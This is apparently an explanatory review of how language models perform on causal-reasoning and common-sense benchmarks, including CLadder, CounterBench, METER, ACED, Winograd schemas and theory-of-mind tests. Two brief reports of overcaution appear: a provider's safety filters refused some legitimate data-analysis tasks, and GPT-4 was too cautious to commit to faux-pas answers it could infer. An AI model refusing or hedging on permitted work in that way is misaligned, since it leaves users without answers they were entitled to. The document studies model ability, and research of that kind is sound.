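Deleting a single word sharply changed GPT-5.2's accuracy on some questions. Clarke and colleagues asked it the same question about marginal probability 100 times, apparently with reasoning turned off, and it was right every time. After they removed "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong nearly every time. It answered another, almost identical question correctly only 8% of the time, but deleting any of several unimportant words raised that to nearly 100%. This resembles earlier models' sensitivity to formatting, and it is a problem for anyone who relies on quick answers to such questions. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy on this type of question rose from 74.9% to 99.1%, so its reasoning mode may not have the same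 weakness.

### Whether models learned CLadder's patterns

Clarke and colleagues think the leading models most likely picked up CLadder's patterns from their training data. Copies of the questions have been online in many places since 2023. The researchers also showed that models can learn these patterns easily. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% at first, more than 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions, and more than 94% after 16,000. GPT-5.5 did equally well on the new questions and the public ones, so it had not simply memorised answers. It could still have relied on learned patterns, which would carry over to new questions from the same program.

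Several results do not fit well with the explanation that the models had absorbed CLadder's quirks. The collider pattern is the easiest to learn, so models that had absorbed those quirks should have done much better on collider questions than GPT-5.2, which got only 58.6% right with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 69.7%. The forest did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, while the three reasoning models scored between 88.9% and 94.0%. The patterns the forest learned therefore cannot explain the models' success on these questions, although a subtler pattern might.

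Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.5's score from 81.4% to 94.7%, and its accuracy on deterministic counterfactuals from 70.1% to 94.0%. A calculation in several steps should benefit from reasoning, but comparing two numbers should not need it. GPT-4, whose training data ended well before CLadder's release, got 98.5% of the average treatment effects right. Comparing the first two numbers is an obvious thing to try, and a model can do it without having seen CLadder.

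A high score on CLadder therefore cannot show that a model reasons formally about causes, because much simpler methods score nearly as well. There is less evidence for the narrower claim that today's models score well because they were trained on CLadder.

### CounterBench

Models that can reason about counterfactuals should also do well on a different test of that skill. Clarke and colleagues used the benchmark from *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,200 counterfactual questions about made-up words. Half the answers are "yes".

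In one question, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb. Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee? The correct answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. A model using CausalCoT answered no because it treated Druk, rather than its absence, as the cause of Plog, and so inferred that Plog would not occur.

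In the tests by Clarke and colleagues, commercial models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The forest, which had trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. The researchers concluded that success on CLadder does not generalise.

Chen and colleagues had already found that results depend heavily on the prompt. With a plain prompt, most of their models were close to chance as well. The plain prompts shown in their paper ask for "yes" or "no" first and reasons second, so the model answers before working through the problem. Their own method, CoIn, gives the model worked examples and has it list the causal links, work out what the observed facts imply, apply the hypothetical change, trace its consequences one at a time and then check them.

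| Who answered | Conditions | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain prompt | 52.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | CausalCoT | 75.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | CoIn | 89.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Plain prompt | 51.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CoIn | 91.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| Two doctoral students | 200 questions | 97.75% | Chen and colleagues |
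| GPT-4o | One-word answer | 52.2% | Clarke and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One-word answer, no reasoning | 49.3% | Clarke and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One-word answer, medium reasoning | 52.1% | Clarke and colleagues |
| Random forest | Trained on CLadder | 79.1% | Clarke and colleagues |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could therefore solve most of these questions when the prompt made it work through them. Its 52.2% score with one-word answers is a poor measure of what it can do, as are the newer models' scores without reasoning.

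The runs with reasoning are harder to explain. At the medium setting, a model should be able to reason privately before giving its one-word answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol had answered 93.4% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals correctly. It may have done little reasoning because the prompt asked for only one word. It may also have interpreted the questions differently than intended. The two students practised on examples and discussed the conventions beforehand, and CoIn's worked examples give a model similar guidance. A model that always gives the same answer also scores 50%, as GPT-4o mini did in four of the five categories in the original study. Chen and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so neither study shows how a reasoning model performs on CounterBench when the prompt asks for its working.

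The forest's 79.1% is also a problem for CounterBench. A method that only guessed at CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals should not be able to solve a test made entirely of counterfactuals, so the wording of CounterBench's questions must give away many of the answers. CounterBench therefore cannot reliably show whether success on CLadder is genuine.

The same comparison weakens the argument that leading models learned CLadder's patterns. The four open models that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder scored between 59.2% and 71.5% on CounterBench, so some of what they learned carried over. If the commercial models had picked up the same patterns by accident, they should have shown a similar advantage, but they showed none. Clarke and colleagues infer that these models are not relying on the combination of features that the forest uses.

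### Tests designed against shortcuts

One remedy is to write questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second is whether the monsoon causes an increase in both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar question it has seen will be wrong. The test is meant for comparing training methods. Models trained only on answers did poorly, and those also trained on the intermediate steps did better.

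Leban and colleagues instead generate a new causal graph, story and table of data for each problem. The model has to write code to analyse the data, and some of the recorded values are noisy. In one problem, soil permeability influences both erosion and farmers' decisions about whether to irrigate, but nobody has measured it. The model must decide which variables it should not adjust for and whether the question can be answered from the data. For some problems it cannot, and the correct response is to decline to give a figure.

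GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 96.1% of the tasks with a single right-or-wrong answer over three runs, and passed 94.1% of them in all three runs. GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% on average and 70.6% in all three. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% on average, partly because its provider's safety filters refused some tasks. There were only about 34 such tasks, so each was worth about 3 percentage points, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 is too large for that to matter much. Changing the story and variable names had little effect on the results, which suggests that the models were not relying on familiar examples of cause and effect.

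The code that generates these problems is public, as CLadder's was, so future models could learn its patterns. Clarke and colleagues recommend either keeping such code private or training a simple model on the same questions and reporting its score alongside the language models' scores. Such a comparison can still miss patterns. Clarke and colleagues note that Pacchiardi and colleagues had already searched many tests for surface features that predict the right answers and concluded that CLadder was among the least open to shortcuts.

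## Causal knowledge and causal experiments, 2023 to 2026

Formal tests of causal reasoning supply the facts about what affects what. Outside a test, somebody has to look those facts up or work them out from evidence. Most people learned that mountains are cold by reading or hearing it, but they could also find this out by comparing temperatures in towns at different altitudes or by carrying a thermometer uphill. Language models were already good at recalling causal facts in 2023, but they have been slower to learn to find causes from evidence. A high score on a causal test can come from either ability.

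### Which of two things causes the other

Measurements of two correlated variables often fit either causal direction equally well. Statistical methods add assumptions to choose between the two. One method, LiNGAM, assumes that the effect is a straight-line function of the cause plus noise that does not follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the noise left over after fitting a line is independent of the supposed cause only if the supposed direction is correct.

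A standard test for such methods is the Tübingen collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, with measurements of each. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT models identified which variable was the cause with high accuracy from the variables' names alone. In an earlier experiment on the same pairs, reported in *LMPriors* (2022), a language model that read descriptions of the variables was right 83.5% of the time, while a statistical method that used the measurements was right 58.7% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to only 84.5%.

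A statistical method does better than a language model when the answer has to come from numerical data. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by putting simulated measurements into the prompt. The statistical method LiNGAM consistently found the right causal direction, and the language models did worse, even when given simplified instructions for carrying out LiNGAM. Those models had to do the statistics within their written answers, whereas models of 2026 can write and run code for it.

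### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models can state causal facts without understanding causes. They start from the theorem that, without causal assumptions, passive observations cannot determine what an intervention would do. More data does not remove this limit, so training on more text should not either. Yet models often answer causal questions correctly. *Causal Parrots* proposes that this is because the text itself contains the assumptions. A model can learn the sentence "higher altitude lowers the temperature" like any other sequence of words, but the sentence also describes the effect of an intervention.

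Their main example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which probably exists because wealth raises both. A reader cannot infer this from a table of countries alone, but one who has read that wealth explains both can conclude that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the relevant causal fact was in its training text and repeating it lowered the training error. They concede that they cannot prove this, because a proof would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the text and showing that repeating them is the best way to lower the training error. They therefore tested only whether models' answers look like recitation.

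One of their own results counts against the strongest form of the conjecture. They gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 statements about causal links between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and asked what followed. GPT-3 answered none of the six questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all six. No training text could have contained these facts, so GPT-4 must have combined the statements in the prompt. The test was small, and the inference is simple: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. GPT-4 may well have learned that pattern from text, but applying it to invented things takes more than recalling a memorised fact.

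They also object to the Tübingen pairs as a test. The researchers who compiled the collection do not guarantee that all its answers are right, and some pairs make little sense as cause and effect. One pair is the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk, and it is unclear what intervening on the week would mean.

### Textbook graphs and newer ones

Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors, later helped test how much of the success was memorisation. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) looked at causal graphs from BNLearn, a collection researchers have used since long before language models. They gave GPT-4 a dataset's name and part of its contents and asked for the rest.

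GPT-4 listed exactly the right variables for three of six graphs when given only each graph's name. It must have memorised them, because nobody could deduce from the name which variables a researcher chose. When the prompt also listed the variables, GPT-4 drew every arrow correctly in three small graphs. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because general knowledge would be enough to get many of the arrows right.

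One of these graphs, Earthquake, also appears in the tests by Zečević and colleagues. In this graph, a burglar alarm may lead two people, John and Mary, to phone. When the researchers asked about two variables at a time, GPT-4 replied that it had no information about John or Mary. When the prompt included the dataset's name, it reproduced the whole graph. GPT-4 had evidently memorised the graph but did not use it to answer the questions about pairs of variables.

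Srivastava and colleagues then took four graphs from scientific studies published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 could not list their variables or fill in their arrows from memory. It did better when the researchers had it work through a graph step by step, from each variable to its effects. The table gives the F1 score for the arrows, from 0 to 1. On Asia, a BNLearn graph about the same size as the three smaller graphs in the table, the step-by-step method had scored 0.93.

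| Graph | Variables | Language model alone | Best method using data alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The combined method changes the PC algorithm, which deletes links that the data do not support. The changed version keeps every link that the language model proposed and uses the model's arrow directions first. The last column shows the better of two versions for each graph, which slightly overstates the method's performance. Still, knowledge and data evidently corrected different mistakes, although neither was useful on the largest graph.

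Some of the model's errors may be legitimate disagreements with the experts. The Alzheimer's graph includes any arrow that at least two of five experts proposed, and the experts disagreed a good deal. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, by Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024), participants rated GPT-4's graphs as the most accurate, slightly ahead of those by experts and far ahead of those that algorithms had learned from data. However, people tend to give higher ratings to graphs that look plausible, and a surprising arrow can be correct.

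The two sides of the 2023 dispute were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zečević and colleagues say that Kıcıman's group accepted an early version of the parrot argument as a reasonable explanation of its results. They in turn recommend language models as a head start for causal research, and admit that a model's answers may not show whether it understands a causal fact or only knows it. Srivastava and colleagues add that even memorisation alone would be useful, because most new studies include many variables whose relations are already known.

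### Causes in a particular case

A better test of understanding uses questions about causes that no earlier text could have described. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) distinguish general causal facts, such as the fact that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, from causes in a particular case, such as whether smoking caused one patient's cancer. Kıcıman's group had also reported strong results on everyday counterfactuals. Zhao and colleagues point out that these came from CRASS, a simple test whose questions typically state one event and ask what would have happened without it. Real cases usually involve a longer story and several interacting events.

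*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has three questions about each of 4,145 short passages, one for each rung of the ladder of causation. In the paper's example, a clot blocks a patient's coronary artery and the heart muscle deteriorates for four hours before treatment. The questions are what caused the lack of blood flow, what a procedure to reopen the artery would do, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

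To prevent models from answering through general knowledge alone, Li and colleagues gave three leading models each cause and effect without the passage. They kept a pair only if none of the three models identified a causal link. They then tested models on multiple-choice questions with five options, where random guessing gets 20% right.

| Who answered | Cause in the passage | Effect of a new action | What would have happened otherwise |
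|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

The human figures come from five students who answered questions on 100 of the passages. This sample is large enough to show that the gaps of about 10 and 18 points on the harder questions are real, but the gap of about 2 points on the first kind could be chance. Model size made little difference to finding a cause in the passage, where a version of Qwen3 with eight times as many parameters scored 87.3%. But the larger version beat the smaller one by 18 points on both of the harder kinds of question.

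There were four kinds of wrong options. The table gives an example of each, using the heart patient, and the share of Gemini 3 Flash's errors that each kind accounted for. Gemini 3 Flash is a smaller model in the same family as Gemini 3 Pro.

| Kind of wrong option | Example | Cause | New action | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant | The patient entered hospital on January 12 | 45.6% | 21.4% | 16.5% |
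| Not supported by the passage | The procedure will halve the risk of death | 28.9% | 45.9% | 50.5% |
| Contradicts the passage or question | Earlier detection would have changed nothing | 12.0% | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| Cause and effect reversed | The lack of blood flow caused the clot | 13.6% | 14.6% | 6.7% |

The model chose about 190 irrelevant facts on the first kind of question and 230 on the last. Their share of its errors fell because its other errors increased much faster, with unsupported statements rising from about 120 to 700. Li and colleagues conclude that models rely less on the passage as the questions become hypothetical. In an analysis of Qwen3-4B's internal activity, the relevant sentences had about a third less influence on the chosen option for the two harder kinds of question. But pointing out those sentences in the prompt raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 4.6 points, so overlooking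 them cannot be the only cause of the errors.

The test also counts an option as wrong if the passage does not support it, even when it is a sensible guess about the world. Another limit is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and options, which people then edited. Zhao and colleagues add that the passages come mostly from Wikipedia and news, not from the clinical or legal records where people would want such reasoning. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

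Current models identify causal structure well when a story describes it fully. In the data-analysis tests by Leban and colleagues, all twelve models recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error came afterwards, when they claimed the data could answer a causal question that it could not. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones, which a scientist would investigate by running an experiment.

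### Repairing a system by experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can choose their own experiments. Each task is a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The model can read 26 signals and adjust about 25 controls. It can run 15 experiments, each of which either measures 400 units as they are or changes some controls on a new batch of 400. It can also run code on the results. It must then recommend a fix and explain the cause.

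If $U(a)$ is the expected true output after a fix $a$, $U(\varnothing)$ the output with no change, and $a^*$ the best fix that an exhaustive search of the simulator found, the score for the repair is

$$B(a)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{U(a)-U(\varnothing)}{U(a^*)-U(\varnothing)}\right)$$

A repair passes if it recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement. The simulator counts a system as solved only if the repair passes and the explanation is mostly right. The explanation must name a signal that tracks the hidden cause, identify the misleading correlations, and give the direction of each effective control's effect.

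#### A greenhouse with a low yield

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs about 12.1 times a day, although the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate prevents plants from taking up nutrients, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. The model cannot observe the nutrient problem, but it can measure dead leaf tissue. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the yield only because all three depend on the planting date, so changing the temperature or moisture would not help. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls reduce the yield at high doses.

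A good investigation would change irrigation alone, find that more of it raises the yield, and then try several rates. The right rate raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, and a repair would need to reach about 1,005 to pass. Knowing about greenhouses doesn't help, because the test assigns the controls' effects at random, so irrigation might do nothing in another greenhouse.

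Other systems mislead because the correlation has the opposite sign from the real effect, because a control improves the reported output but not the true one, or because two separate causes each account for part of the loss.

#### Where investigations stop

On average over three runs, GPT-6 Astra solved 43% of 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models solved less than 4%. Results varied a lot between runs. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs. The simulator can check every experiment as if it were the final answer, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. The table covers each model's first run.

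| Share of systems in which the model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested an effective control on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Ran a fix that works | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

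The GPT-6 models nearly always found an effective control and the right direction, but often missed the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to isolate an effective control, and it could explain fewer than half of its successful repairs. Once models had run a working fix, they recommended it 95% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra repaired systems with two separate causes of failure in one of 18 attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. They did no better when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, which also required fixing a second cause.

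#### The same models with the question supplied

Chen and colleagues also gave models yes-or-no questions about other simulated systems, such as whether one named variable affects another. The models could again request data and interventions, but each question now specified what to compare. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% right in at least one setup, and the two GPT-6 models' best scores were 94% and 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% to 100% on these questions, although it had repaired almost nothing.

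Deciding what to test therefore seems much harder for these models than reading the result of a test, though the comparison is not exact because a repair also requires finding a dose and keeping track of many results. Record-keeping was part of the difficulty. On each turn of the repair task, a model had access only to its latest result, its own notes and whatever it could retrieve by running code. With access to its full history, GPT-6 Astra solved 56% of systems instead of 41%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's share did not change.

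A simple script fixed 51% of the systems, nearly matching the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, tested the top three in both directions, and then adjusted the dose. Correlations were thus useful for deciding what to test first, although they were a poor basis for choosing a fix. The script had the advantages of keeping all its data in memory and selecting controls directly instead of describing them in words. However, it explained the causes poorly and never fixed a system with two separate causes.

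The study reports no human scores, so readers cannot tell whether 43% is good or bad. Fifteen experiments are few for 25 controls, and psychologists have found that people make systematic errors even with three variables. An experienced grower would also lose much of their advantage, because the effects are random. Chen and colleagues propose adding systems in which knowledge of the field narrows the search without revealing the answer, which would be closer to how scientists work.

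## Common-sense tests from 2011 to GPT-4

Unlike the simulated greenhouse repairs, where knowing about greenhouses didn't help, common-sense tests require only everyday knowledge. This knowledge has long been hard to give to machines, because people rarely write it down and because they use each piece of it in many different ways. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that if an object doesn't fit into a container, it won't fit into a smaller one either. People use this fact to pack a suitcase, follow a story about somebody packing, and judge whether an article will fit its word limit.

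### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding. A program gets one sentence of the pair and chooses between the two nouns, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

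Levesque's rules excluded pairs that word statistics could solve. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast doesn't qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The pairing gives further protection. The two sentences differ in only a word or two, so any clue in the shared part, such as which noun is closer to the pronoun, suggests the same answer for both and is wrong for one. If a program understands a share $k$ of the pairs and answers the rest from such clues, its accuracy is

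$$k+\frac{1-k}{2}=\frac{1+k}{2}$$

A score of 90% would then mean that it understood 80% of the pairs.

Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. The only competition, in 2016, used 60 similar questions that the organisers collected from existing texts. The best of six programs got 58% right. Most of the others contained only the facts they needed for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. A later program solved 84.2% of the schemas when its developer prepared the sentences and the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software processed the sentences. The main obstacle was therefore getting knowledge into the program, more than reasoning with it.

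Language models avoid this step, because they learn from ordinary text. In 2018 Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and had a language model choose the more probable sentence:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,\{\text{trophy, suitcase}\}} P(\text{the sentence with } c \text{ in place of "it"})$$

This gave the right answer for 63.8% of the schemas. GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019. Later that year, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1% for RoBERTa, a language model, after further training on similar questions. People had scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another. GPT-3 reached 88.3% in 2020 without the extra training.

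### Tests with the easy questions filtered out

Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted that their model had acquired common sense. People who write many questions tend to repeat themselves without noticing, and a model can learn the resulting patterns. For WinoGrande, a much larger test of the same kind, they paid online workers to write 77,000 questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear. They then tried to automatically remove questions that contained such patterns.

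Their filter first used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers. It then trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the answers to other questions from these numbers. Each question $e$ received a score:

$$\text{score}(e)=\frac{\text{correct predictions for } e}{\text{all predictions for } e}$$

In each round, the filter removed the 500 highest-scoring questions among those that scored at least 0.75, and it stopped when fewer than 500 qualified. This left 12,282 questions. One removed question was about a monkey that loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. A model could answer by matching the pleasant word "exciting" to the object the monkey liked. But knowing that animals play with things that excite them is arguably common sense too, so the filter may have removed some fair questions.

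RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered questions, while people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa also needed extensive training, which an adult would not. It scored 58.6% after training on 640 questions and 79.1% after training on 40,938.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) used a filter to repair SWAG, a test that had stayed hard for models for only months. SWAG described an event and offered four possible next sentences, one written by a person and three by a language model. When it came out in 2018, the best models scored under 60% and people scored 88%, but a newer language model, BERT, soon passed 86%. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT still got 74.8% right when they removed the description and left only the four endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. Guessing would give 25%, so BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text.

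HellaSwag generated its wrong endings with a better language model and replaced any that BERT could easily recognise. One wrong ending that survived tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People chose the right ending 95.6% of the time and BERT 47.3%.

Filters like these make a test hard for the models of the time, much as ImageNet-A was hard for the network whose mistakes were used to select its images, but not necessarily for later models. In 2023 OpenAI reported GPT-4's scores on both tests when the prompt included a few worked examples.

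| Test | Best model at release, 2019 | GPT-4, 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 79.1% | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| HellaSwag | 47.3% | 95.3% | 95.6% |

The human figures are majority votes, of three workers for each WinoGrande question and five for each HellaSwag question. If one worker is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

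$$3p^2-2p^3$$

This equals 94% when $p$ is about 85%, so GPT-4's 87.5% could have been as good as a typical worker's score. But workers probably get the same badly written questions wrong, which would make a typical worker's true score higher than 85%.

GPT-4 did well on WinoGrande, but a specially trained model had already reached about 91% by 2021. People still outperformed AI on visual common sense, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2024.

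### Why the makers of the test were not persuaded

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped Levesque develop the Winograd challenge, had expected that a program able to solve the schemas would have common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which they co-wrote in 2022, accepts that models had solved the schemas but reports little evidence that the models could reliably reason with common sense.

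Some of the questions were flawed. Other researchers had found that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The answer is easy to guess because people talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees. WinoGrande also has poor questions, including one that mentions "round tables" and "square tablecloths" and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. Its filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered questions were unpaired, so clues in the shared wording could again reveal the answer.

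The known word associations explain only a small part of the high scores. A program that solved those 37 sentences and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57%, far below 90%. Leaks may explain more, since the schemas had been on the web for years before the first model did well on them. When Elazar and colleagues tried to correct for leaks, leftover patterns and lenient scoring together, accuracy dropped significantly. Their experiments covered only models with extra training on such questions, so the result may not apply to GPT-3 or GPT-4.

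Even a perfect set of schemas would cover little of common sense. Only one of the original schemas involves reasoning about what somebody else knows or believes, and the set hardly covers crafts or farming. Davis collected 157 common-sense benchmarks, but almost none of the text-based ones let a model answer in its own words. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) argues that many tests were put together ad hoc, without a theory of what common sense includes. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) still lists multiple-choice formats, leaked questions and inconsistent human baselines as common problems with reasoning benchmarks.

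Some critics had objected to the challenge before any program did well on it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would produce clever techniques for solving schemas "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013 that programs should also have to explain their answers. The organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark explanations. When researchers later tested models on explanations, those that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation.

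Kocijan and colleagues concluded that no large set of short, similar questions is likely to be an adequate test. They suggested longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a whole document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Such tasks are harder to mark, which is one reason researchers had preferred the schemas.

### What Sam believes is in the bag

Theory of mind, the part of common sense that the schemas had almost left out, became the subject of a public dispute in 2023. It is the ability to work out what other people know, believe, want or intend, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something that the child knows is wrong.

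In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave language models stories about characters with false beliefs. In one story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, does not look inside and reads the label. The model must complete a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what she has found. The right answer is chocolate, because that is what Sam believes is in the bag. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The right answer is that John will look for the cat in the basket.

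In the first version of the study, from February 2023, Kosinski concluded that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), changing small details of the two stories. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
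|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
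| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is on the first one | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has evidently not learned the general method, so it should not get credit for knowing 99% of multiplication. The argument is strongest for the question about Mark, because that question adds hardly anything to the story and GPT-3.5 seems to have learned that characters in such stories look in the wrong place.

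One result was less stable than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 favoured the right answer for the transparent bag when the prompt said that Sam loved eating what she had found. Ullman had first reported a wrong answer for this prompt too, and traced the difference to an extra space in the prompt.

#### GPT-4 and the altered stories

GPT-4 came out a month after these tests. Kosinski revised the study several times that year in response to criticism, and the later versions have controls much like Ullman's alterations. Each of 40 new tasks has a false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief is true, and reversed copies of all four. Each story has two questions, and a model solves a task only if it answers all 16 correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

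This scoring is strict because a model that answers each question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, solves a task with probability only $p^{16}$. GPT-4's 75% would then correspond to answering 98% of single questions correctly, and GPT-3.5's 20% to 90%, so the two models may have been closer than their task scores suggest.

GPT-4 answered correctly after some changes to the story that had made GPT-3.5 fail. It was right 99.6% of the time when a cousin told Sam about the popcorn and Sam believed it, and 88.5% of the time when Sam looked inside the bag and then read the label. The lower figure fits Ullman's observation that a label at the end of the story strongly influenced GPT-3.5's answers.

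GPT-4 still failed on stories about transparent containers. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tested the June 2023 version on 14 such stories, 20 times each. In one, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say what she loves eating. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

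They then added one missing step at a time. Stating that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Stating that Anna looked at it raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Stating instead that she recognised what was written on the label gave an accuracy of only 27%, so the extra length of the story cannot explain the gain.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could reason about beliefs but often failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. This is a different kind of common-sense failure from the one Ullman proposed. The sentence that helped most also supplies much of the answer, since Anna's belief follows almost directly from what she recognises. The model also had to answer in a few words, with no room to reason first.

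### Comparisons with people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues gave the same tests to GPT and LLaMA2 models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something.

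Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could draw the right inference about the speaker but was too cautious to commit to it. LLaMA2 beat people on the same task, apparently because it tended to answer that the speaker was ignorant regardless of the story. GPT-4's low score and LLaMA2's high score were therefore both misleading measures of ability. A smaller study, *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, found no significant difference between GPT-4 and typically developing people on an advanced test.

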